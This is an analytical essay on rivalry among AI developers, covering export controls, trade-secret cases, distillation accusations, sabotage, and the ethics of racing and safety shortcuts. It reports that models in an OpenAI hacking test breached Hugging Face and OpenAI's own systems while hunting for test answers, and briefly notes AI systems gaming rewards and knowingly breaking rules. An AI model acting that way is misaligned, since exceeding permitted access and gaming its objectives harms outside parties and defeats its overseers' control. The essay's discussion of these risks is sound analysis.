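The US Commerce Department said it restricted exports to more Chinese organisations to stop the Chinese government from acquiring the computing power to build AI systems and quantum computers for military use, CyberScoop reported. China's Commerce Ministry accuses Washington of pursuing a monopoly over computing power and trying to suppress competition, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

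These two accounts are compatible, because the same chips can train a chatbot or a targeting system. A government worried only about the Chinese army could try to block only sales to military customers, but American officials say the army could get chips from civilian companies, so the controls have to cover the whole country. The controls slow down civilian developers whatever their purpose, and the dispute is over whether Washington wants that result or merely accepts it.

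One statement from the time suggests that the US government wanted to hold China back. Three weeks before the 2022 rules, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that in advanced chips the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Later decisions are harder to explain either by that motive or by fear of what the chips could do. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain weaker AI chips in China. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a stronger one, the H200, in return for a 25% share. A government that thought these chips very dangerous, or that was determined to hold China back above all else, would not have allowed the sales in exchange for a share of the proceeds. By then the controls had also become a source of revenue and leverage in trade talks.

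Export controls on advanced chips do seem to hinder Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Still, although China is far behind in computing power, its models are not as far behind.

China has also used export controls. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, then suspended them within weeks under a trade truce.

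### Stolen trade secrets

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Prosecutors said that while Ding still worked at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. They also said he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

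The U.S. Department of Justice said when it announced the verdict that Ding had stolen the secrets to benefit the People's Republic of China. But on August 20 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). To be guilty of espionage, Ding had to intend the theft to benefit a foreign government or know that it would. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. At most, he found, the evidence suggested that Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

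Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing his conviction.

On October 19 the US government went further than the court had by imposing sanctions on Ding's company and on MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups, along with three entities that MiraclePlus manages or owns through its funds. It accuses them of taking part in, supporting or profiting from the theft. Officials decide on sanctions, so the government has not had to prove this accusation in court, where the espionage charge failed.

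Ding's case is strong evidence that one employee stole from a frontier developer, but much weaker evidence that a rival frontier developer did, because his own company was a small start-up.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued its direct rival OpenAI in September 2025. It claimed that OpenAI had encouraged eight xAI employees, who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She dismissed an amended version in June and refused to allow another because continuing would be "futile", according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

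The amended suit centred on one engineer, Xuechen Li. Lin held that asking a candidate about past projects is routine in hiring and doesn't amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains. She also found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed any secrets. She did not decide whether Li took anything. xAI is suing him separately and alleges that he admitted stealing secrets about its chatbot, Grok. Konduparty (2026) reports that Li denies wrongdoing.

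### The distillation dispute

Far more companies face accusations of distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

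In April, a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them. The next day the White House promised to share information with American developers and help them build defences, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

The security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed official charge on September 8, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Three weeks later, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling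 models* (2026).

China's Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the copying happened, because American developers hold the account records. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers pointed to a lack of evidence when American officials accused Moonshot in July of using distillation to build Kimi K3. The agencies' September document is more specific, but some of its dates don't fit. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list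 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until the end of September 2025. All the Claude models on the list also came out after the first version of R1, so they could have helped only with later versions. These may be careless mistakes in a broadly true charge, but they are a good reason for the agencies to let independent experts examine the records.

A second disagreement is over what makes distillation wrong. The agencies accept that the technique is legitimate but object to using disguised accounts, breaking terms of use and evading regional restrictions. China's Commerce Ministry replies that developers everywhere, including American ones, learn from each other's models, and that calling this an attack is a double standard. That reply doesn't justify the use of disguised accounts. However, Chinese developers have few ways to buy access to American models openly. Anthropic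 doesn't offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it stopped serving mostly Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese developers' strategy and argue that DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. Some researchers who defended Moonshot pointed instead to technical innovations in Kimi K3. Both sides could be right, since a developer can copy some abilities and invent better ways of training others. An analysis published by Fudan University, in Shanghai, treats the accusations as the start of a new round of American technology controls, a worry that would be sensible even if every accusation were true.

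### Altering answers to a suspected copier

The three agencies recommend a countermeasure that comes close to sabotage. They advise American developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that copying is less useful to them.

Suppose Birch is secretly training a model on the answers of Alder's model, and Alder starts giving Birch slightly worse answers. The effect on Birch's next model could be the same as if Alder had broken into Birch's systems and corrupted its training data, which would plainly be sabotage. But Alder changes only its own product, and Birch can avoid the harm if it stops copying. Alder also wants to protect its work, so this is better described as a defence that works by damaging a rival.

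The defence may harm honest customers. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller and Alder judges 99% of accounts correctly, it will flag about ten honest customers for every distiller. An honest customer who is blocked by mistake at least knows that something is wrong, but one who gets subtly worse answers may act on them.

### Cases of actual damage

The clearest accusation of deliberate damage to AI training involves colleagues at the same company. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It denied rumours that the disruption had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. The company later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance said he denied responsibility and blamed someone else. Chinese media reported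 that he had been unhappy with his share of the team's computing resources. If so, the case has little to do with the race between companies and resembles the rivalry between workers in economists' first studies of sabotage.

In January 2025, DeepSeek restricted new registrations as its chatbot became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store. The company blamed "large-scale malicious attacks". A Chinese security firm traced the traffic to IP addresses in the United States, but attackers can use other people's computers, so the addresses don't show who was responsible. The timing would suit a competitor, but a famous new service also attracts criminals and pranksters.

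The best-documented break-in was an accident. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had breached some of its systems, but it didn't know which model the agent had used. According to *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI identified the agent as its own on July 21. OpenAI had been running a hacking test on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, and they breached Hugging Face while looking for the answers.

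OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended", and there are good reasons to believe it. The models also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, which a plan to harm Hugging Face would not explain. Hugging Face is not a close competitor of OpenAI. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. Sabotage has to be deliberate, so this was not sabotage, although OpenAI was responsible for the test and the weak isolation that let the models out.

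For at least five days, Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. It was on good terms with OpenAI, and the two companies quickly began working together. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese developer's systems instead, the Chinese government might have mistaken the accident for an American attack. Under MAIM, in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, it might then have retaliated.

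The most destructive acts came from a state. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Amazon said that drone strikes had damaged two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran's Fars news agency said that the attack in Bahrain was meant to reveal how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The motive Fars gave was military, though the work it had in mind may have included AI. Iran is not a serious contender to build frontier AI, and the data centres also served many ordinary businesses. The strikes show that large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, which matters for any state that plans to threaten or rely on them.

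### Why sabotage might be rare, or hidden

None of these cases involves one frontier developer deliberately damaging another's project. Part of the reason may be that theft and obstruction are more attractive than sabotage. A stolen design helps the thief against every competitor, whereas sabotage weakens only one. Obstruction carries much less legal risk than theft or sabotage.

The law probably deters companies more than it deters individuals. Ding will serve less than a year if he loses his appeal, and he owes less than some AI engineers earn in a few months. A company that attacked a rival could lose its customers and face enormous damages, and its executives could go to prison. But Lin's ruling in the xAI case shows how hard it is to hold a company liable for what an employee may have done, and a careful executive could leave no record of an order. The law deters even less between the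 United States and China, because neither country's courts can easily punish companies or officials in the other.

Shared investors and suppliers give some companies another reason for restraint. Google competes with Anthropic, but it has also invested billions of dollars in it and sells it computing power. A company that owned 14% of a rival would lose $14 billion if it launched an attack that cut the rival's value by $100 billion. Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. These ties restrain OpenAI less than Google, because OpenAI would lose no investment if Anthropic failed. They are weaker still between American and Chinese developers, and export controls weaken them further by pushing Chinese developers towards Chinese chips.

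Sabotage may also happen without the public knowing. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual. The company told its employees but not the public or the FBI, and the break-in became known only when The New York Times reported it more than a year later. ByteDance, too, confirmed its intern's dismissal only after rumours had spread online.

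If each attack had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that all five of five attacks stayed hidden, and a 12% chance that all 20 of 20 did. A lack of public cases would therefore be fairly good evidence against frequent sabotage but poor evidence against a handful of attacks. The chance of discovery may be even lower for the most useful kind of sabotage, which makes a model slightly worse without stopping its training. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, and a developer whose new model disappoints will usually look for its own mistakes first.

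## Does competition excuse a shortcut?

Hardly anyone would defend corrupting a rival's training data as fair play, but more people would defend a shortcut. Suppose Alder skips its last three weeks of tests because Birch is about to launch. Its executives might say that business is a game and they played it hard, that Alder would have gone under if it had waited, or that Birch would have released something worse.

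### Business as a game

Albert Carr made the classic case for the first defence in a 1968 Harvard Business Review article, "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?". He compared business to poker, in which players deceive one another and nobody thinks less of them for it. Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* quotes him as writing that the "ethics of business are game ethics, different from the ethics of religion". Carr thought that companies should obey the law but need not follow private morality beyond that. According to the outline *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, he also believed that a company that refused to operate this way would put itself at a serious disadvantage.

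Poker is a fair comparison for some of what Alder does. If Alder hides its launch date, it fools only Birch, which does the same to Alder. But poker players can lose only what they bet, whereas skipping a test mainly endangers people who never chose to take part, because the untested model could help someone build a weapon.

The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), agrees with Carr that competition permits some conduct that would be wrong elsewhere, but he limits this permission to tactics that help produce the benefits to outsiders that justify competition. For example, sellers who undercut each other are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by cutting its price but all end up earning less. Society still makes them compete, and even forbids them to agree on prices, because buyers benefit.

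Heath gives an example from Hungary of a tactic that fails this test. In 1994, soon after the government privatised food production, some paprika makers ground old paint into their product to improve its colour, and much of the paint contained lead. Competitors felt they had to do the same, and an epidemic of lead poisoning followed. The producers took advantage of buyers, who couldn't see what was in the spice. Heath also condemns companies that save money by pushing their costs onto others, for example through pollution or threats to safety.

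A skipped safety test can do both, because customers can't see that it is missing and outsiders may bear much of the harm. In Heath's view, Alder isn't excused just because no law required the test, since companies must also respect the purpose of the rules and not look for loopholes. If Alder instead automates the test and gets equally good results in a day, it has really lowered its costs. Heath notes that managers are usually best placed to know whether a saving is real or comes at someone else's expense.

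His argument also supports some agreements between developers. Price-fixing by rivals harms their customers, but an agreement not to release untested models would protect outsiders.

Arthur Applbaum is more sceptical about professions that claim special permissions, such as law, business and government. *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000) examines their arguments and concludes that institutions ordinarily can't "mint moral permissions" for acts that would otherwise be wrong. Knowing how the game is played doesn't mean agreeing to it. In an example of Applbaum's that Heath reports, a used-car buyer fully expects the dealer to lie, but this doesn't entitle the dealer to do so.

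Applbaum thinks hard competition usually wrongs the loser, although the good results of the whole system may outweigh the wrong. Even on this view, Alder would need to show that the race as a whole does outsiders more good than harm. That is difficult when people in the industry say its products might kill everyone.

### Pressure and ruin

Alder's second defence is that it had no real choice. This could be a justification or an excuse. *Justification Defenses And Just Convictions* (Schopp, 1993) explains that a justification marks an act as acceptable in the circumstances, while an excuse spares someone punishment without making the act acceptable. *Justification and Excuse* (Ferzan, 2011) adds that excuses concern how much blame a person deserves. According to *Justifications and excuses* (Baron, 2005), philosophers and lawyers disagree about exactly how to separate the two, but the rough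 distinction is enough here. If pressure justified Alder's shortcut, every company under the same pressure could take one too. If pressure only excuses it, people may judge Alder's executives less harshly, but a regulator should still stop them.

Heath writes that a rival's cheating gives a competitor "at best an excuse for doing so, never a justification". He takes the excuse seriously, because an athlete who takes drugs makes it very hard for the others to win without them. A surgeon who performs needless operations, by contrast, puts no pressure on other surgeons to do the same.

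Criminal law is strict about such excuses. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the law in many American states, allows a defence of duress only to someone who gave in to unlawful force, or the threat of it, that a person of reasonable firmness couldn't have resisted. It denies the defence to people who recklessly put themselves in a situation where such threats were likely. Losing customers to Birch is not a threat of unlawful force. A moral judgement can be more lenient than a court's, but it should still depend on whether Alder could have held out and how it got into this position.

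Companies can exaggerate how badly a delay would hurt them. OpenAI halted some training and later scrapped a finished model, and it was still near the top of the rankings afterwards. A company that rich can't easily claim that a three-week wait would have destroyed it. The claim is more believable from a start-up with one product and two months' cash, but if the start-up fails, its investors lose money they chose to risk and its engineers look for other jobs, which is a weak excuse for endangering strangers' lives.

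Developers also chose to enter the race. OpenAI and Anthropic could see the pressure coming, because OpenAI's 2018 charter warned of a race without time for precautions and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. People who foresee pressure can still have some excuse for giving in to it. A volunteer firefighter who panics in a burning house deserves some sympathy, even though he chose to go in. But he has seconds to decide, while a developer has years to build up reserves, plan for longer tests and warn investors that it will sometimes launch late. A board that approves a shortcut at every launch therefore can't keep claiming that the pressure was unexpected.

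Alder's lobbying can help show whether it means its excuse. Heath argues that companies shouldn't oppose rules that correct a market failure, and he calls it doubly unethical to profit from such a failure and then fight to preserve it. If Alder says it would have finished its tests had Birch done the same, it should welcome a law that requires both companies to finish.

### If Alder doesn't, Birch will

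The replaceability argument holds that if Alder didn't take the shortcut, someone else, perhaps someone worse, would. If the argument succeeds, the shortcut is justified and Alder needs no excuse.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 essay, also published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist wishes that nobody did such work but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover thinks this reasoning is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, though most people distrust it because a hired killer could say the same. Asking what would happen if everyone acted this way doesn't help, because a full description of the act includes the fact that a replacement is waiting. Glover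 also doesn't admire people who refuse only to keep their own hands clean, since others may suffer as a result.

Glover looks instead for consequences that the scientist has overlooked. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, which the replacement might not have done. Refusing on principle might make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some acts also start what Glover calls a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A shortcut could easily start one. If Alder skips its tests and Birch then skips some too, Alder can't use Birch's recklessness as a defence, because Alder helped to cause it.

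Alder might also say that its contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch. A week later they return and find 100 beans on each villager's plate. This time, each bandit takes one bean from every plate, so no villager could notice what any one bandit took. The villagers still lose their whole lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, not zero. Likewise, if 100 small shortcuts across the industry together made AI noticeably more dangerous, each would account for a hundredth of the harm.

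Glover gives less weight to complaints about fairness when a person who doesn't take part adds no burden to the others. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) objects that someone who cares about fairness would still think it wrong not to take part. On that view, Alder wrongs the developers that finish their tests, whatever its shortcut does to the total risk.

Derek Parfit (1984) offered another reply in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*. Suppose X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him instantly before it takes effect. Neither X nor Y alone changes whether the man dies, because the other would have killed him anyway. But he would have lived if both had acted differently, so Parfit argues that they harm him together and both act wrongly.

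In a variation, Y acts only because the man is already dying, and the act saves another person's life. X alone is then responsible for the harm, and Y does the right thing. By this reasoning, Alder would be in Y's position only if it would have finished its tests if Birch had, and if its shortcut greatly benefited other people. Both companies are to blame if each would have skipped its tests whatever the other did, and either untested model would have caused the same harm.

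Parfit later gave up the idea that acts can be wrong because of what people do together. "The mistake was mine", he wrote in a draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). Petersson notes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) that the original argument relied mainly on intuitions about harms that would have happened anyway.

In a separate argument in the 1984 chapter, Parfit said that people should count even tiny chances of disaster when the stakes are very high or they take the chance very often. Suppose each part of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically. With 100 reactors of 1,000 parts each, engineers would run that risk a million times in ten days. A developer therefore can't ignore the risk of a shortcut just because the shortcut will probably make no difference. The developer has to estimate how much it changes the total risk.

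### When the safer company cuts a corner

The replaceability argument is most persuasive when a company really is safer than its rival. Suppose that either Alder or Birch will lead the race, and only the leader's AI can cause a disaster. The risk is 10% if Alder leads and 20% if Birch does. Alder has a 40% chance of leading, so the total risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20%, or 16%.

Alder now considers a shortcut that would raise its chance of leading from 40% to 50%, but also raise its own risk from 10% to 14%. Alder would still be safer than Birch, but the total risk would rise from 16% to 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 20%, or 17%. In the 10% of cases where Alder leads instead of Birch, the risk falls by six points, which takes 0.6 points off the total. In the 40% of cases where Alder would have led anyway, the risk rises by four points, which adds 1.6 points. The shortcut avoids raising the total risk only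 if Alder's own risk stays at 12% or less.

Alder has to estimate these figures, and its executives would like the shortcut to pass. The table shows how the result changes if Alder gets one figure wrong in its own favour.

| What Alder believes | Total risk without the shortcut | Total risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| The correct figures | 16% | 17% |
| Its own risk would rise only to 11% | 16% | 15.5% |
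| Its chance of leading would rise to 70% | 16% | 15.8% |
| Birch's risk is 35% | 25% | 24.5% |

Any one of these mistakes makes a harmful shortcut seem good for the public. Alder is especially likely to misjudge its own risk because it wants to skip the tests that would measure that risk.

The calculation also assumes that Birch doesn't react. Suppose Birch takes a similar shortcut, which raises its risk from 20% to 24% and returns Alder's chance of leading to 40%. The total risk is then 20%. Even if each company's risk rose by only two points, the total would be 18%, so a shortcut that passed the 12% test could still do harm.

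Birch may believe that it is the safer company. In an October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio writes that each American developer thinks it must win because only it will use AI morally. They can't all be right. Glover discusses the worry that most people would bend this kind of reasoning to suit themselves, and replies that ordinary people understand such arguments better than critics suppose. But a company that understands the argument still has a financial interest in the answer. If Alder wants others to believe its figures, it should let outsiders who gain nothing from the launch check them first.

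### People who never agreed to the risk

Even if the outsiders confirm that Alder's shortcut would lower the total risk from 16% to 15.5%, Alder would still be exposing people to a danger from its own model that they never accepted, whereas an athlete who takes dangerous drugs has at least chosen to compete. Sinnicks (2022), in *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport*, criticises comparisons like Heath's on similar grounds, because harms that people risk voluntarily differ from harms that others force on them.

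*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026) called uncontrolled AI a threat that none of the Council's members would choose. Many people may expect AI companies to cut corners, but like Applbaum's car buyer, they haven't agreed to it.

A rule against imposing any risk without consent would be too strict, since it would forbid driving. But drivers expose one another to roughly similar risks, and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. The risks and benefits of Alder's shortcut are much less evenly spread. If a disaster would kill all eight billion people, raising its probability from 16% to 17% would mean 80 million more deaths on average. Most of the extra profit would go to Alder's owners, and if the disaster happened, nobody would be left to compensate.

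The promise of better medicines and cheaper goods for everyone may be a good reason to build AI, but it is a weak reason for Alder to take this shortcut, because Birch is about to launch a comparable model anyway. The shortcut would give Alder a better chance of winning the race, but the public would only get a second product three weeks earlier.

Governments can accept some risks on their citizens' behalf, as they do when they license power stations. A law that set an acceptable level of risk would come closer to consent than a company's own safety framework. But American lawmakers could not consent on behalf of people in Brazil or Kenya.

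### Staying at the frontier or leaving

The replaceability argument also divides people who agree that the race is dangerous. Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. A frontier developer can study dangers that appear only in the most capable models, show that a careful company can succeed commercially, and influence rivals and governments more than an outside critic could.

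Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has influenced its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI announced its embedded assessors two months after Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators. The order of events fits Anthropic's argument but doesn't prove that its rivals were following its example.

The earlier example supports Anthropic's bet up to a point. If Alder withdrew before taking any shortcut, Birch would be certain to lead and the total risk would rise from 16% to 20%. But Birch might slow down once it had no rival. If that brought its risk below 16%, the world would be safer without Alder. A careful developer can therefore add to the total risk by competing well, because it makes others hurry.

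Bengio addresses his letter to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He doesn't condemn people who stay, and he accepts that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He adds that people are bad judges of their own reasons for staying. He writes that for years he played down warnings about AI because he needed to believe he could go on doing the work he loved.

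Each researcher who stays may be right that the race would continue without them, as Jacob Coxon's former colleagues believed, but the companies couldn't run it if all such researchers left. Bengio asks them to join the effort to build AI that stays under human control. They could work at LawZero, the non-profit he founded, to which Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in October. As its founder, Bengio has an interest in persuading people to leave, but LawZero also gives those who do something useful to work on, as Glover's scientist would have if he turned down the weapons job.

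The best reply to Bengio is that his appeal will mostly persuade the most cautious members of a safety team, whom the company most needs to keep. If they resign, less cautious people may take their places, and the company will still release its models. Whether someone should stay therefore depends largely on their job. Someone who can delay a dangerous launch may do more good by staying, but someone who mainly removes obstacles to the next release may be speeding up the race, even with good intentions.

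A public resignation can draw attention to a danger in a way that a quiet one would not, and Coxon's did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that senior colleagues who were still at Anthropic endorsed his warning, and their support gave it more force.

His resignation also prompted Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, to explain his own decision in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and he thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. He was about to join the evaluator METR. If developers keep giving outside evaluators close access, people who leave will give up less of the inside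 knowledge that Bengio counts as a real reason to stay.

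## Is it right to try to win the race?

People who defend staying at the frontier usually hope that their own company or country will win. Winning can mean reaching some capability before anyone else, keeping a lead for years, or gaining power that nobody else can resist. Strategists call this kind of dominance a decisive strategic advantage.

One kind of winning doesn't guarantee the others. The United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945 and was the only country to have one for four years, but it was never able to dictate to the Soviet Union. An argument for one kind of winning also may not support the others. Someone who wants new medicines sooner has a reason to want powerful AI early, whoever builds it. Fear that a foreign dictator will gain dominance is a reason to stop him, but it isn't by itself a reason to want dominance for one's own government.

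### The case for racing

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American victory in the race. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares a lead of one to three years to the advantage the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War of 1991, when its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and killed at least 20,000.

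Aschenbrenner fears what an autocrat would do with such power. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might rebel. Robots programmed to obey one leader would remove that check, so a dictatorship might never end. He prefers democracies because they can experiment and correct their mistakes, and he admits he doesn't know what the right values are.

He also thinks a lead would make development safer. A country two months ahead would have to rush, but a country two years ahead could stop for six months at the most dangerous point. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, a leader can take more precautions when its lead is bigger. Once an American victory was certain, Aschenbrenner would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules. His plan therefore needs all three kinds of winning. The United States has to build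 advanced AI first, stay well ahead and become strong enough for its rivals to accept its terms.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman oppose racing but agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance, as long as the United States remained a liberal democracy. But a democracy wouldn't necessarily build AI more safely. In the game Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw players representing China take safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States, though real governments may behave differently.

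Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed in "Racing Toward Clarity", a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states can't tell how far their rivals have got and so assume the worst. Similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Faster progress would shorten this period, and AGI could then help governments predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

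A shorter wait is safer only if haste doesn't make each year much more dangerous. A 4% annual chance of war over three years gives a higher total risk (11.5%) than a 1% annual chance over ten years (9.6%). Kreps also assumes that governments can follow each other's test results and computing power, although she concedes that a state might gain by hiding them. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, expects competition to make companies and countries cut more corners.

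Even if Kreps is right, her argument supports a quick and visible arrival of AGI, and it would apply equally if several countries reached it at the same time. A country that wants dominance has good reason to hide its progress, which would prolong the uncertainty she wants to end.

### Would being first bring dominance?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. One of their reasons is that being first may not bring dominance. If AI advanced through numbered levels, a country at level 16 might have only a slight advantage over a rival at level 15, and dominance might require being at level 30 while the rival was still at 15.

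A lead of a given number of days amounts to more levels when progress is faster. Suppose a rival follows the same path 93 days behind the leader, which is how far behind the best Chinese open-weight model was in December. If each level takes two months, the leader is one or two levels ahead. If AI speeds up research so much that each level takes a week, the leader is 13 levels ahead.

This possibility is the racers' best answer, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would dominate. They add that a rival could steal the leading model. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the highest level would stop a determined and well-funded state. Aschenbrenner also worries about theft and wants American developers to tighten their security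 immediately.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that races could lose, start a war, or help create an AI that nobody controls.

The first risk of racing is losing, since at most one country can win and it might not be the United States. Aschenbrenner himself thinks China could compete, because within a decade it built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He concludes that the United States should try harder. Whether that reduces the risk of losing depends on what China would do if the United States held back. Suppose an American race would certainly provoke China to race too, and China would then have a 40% chance of winning. Racing increases the risk of defeat if China would otherwise have a 30% chance of racing alone and winning, but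 reduces it if that chance would be 60%.

A race could lead to war in several ways. Rendall and colleagues expect it to speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. Some might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might attack first. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would also raise the stakes in the dispute over the island.

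Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that nuclear powers are reluctant to attack one another. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might take the same risk to prevent a rival's dominance.

Racers can answer with an argument by James Fearon in the same collection as Kreps's paper. He doubts that even AGI could reliably destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal, because the attacker couldn't test its plan and the defender could use decoys. If he is right, China has less reason to attack an American project, but the United States also has less reason to race, because its own arsenal would protect it if it came second. Karl Mueller points out in another paper in the collection that either government might still act on a mistaken fear.

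Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' own assumptions make war hard to avoid. The United States could race without war if China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then China wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to hurry. It could try to hide its project, but a project that large would be hard to hide. China might also not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference might calm China, but only if China trusted a promise that nobody could enforce once the United States had won.

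Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially the worst danger. AI systems already find unintended ways to earn the rewards their trainers set, and some knowingly break rules to do so. More power could also help a system pursue almost any goal. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher.

Racing makes this danger worse by leaving less time for safety research and by encouraging secrecy. It also lets the least cautious developer decide for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe enough to build, there would be a 65% chance that at least one built it.

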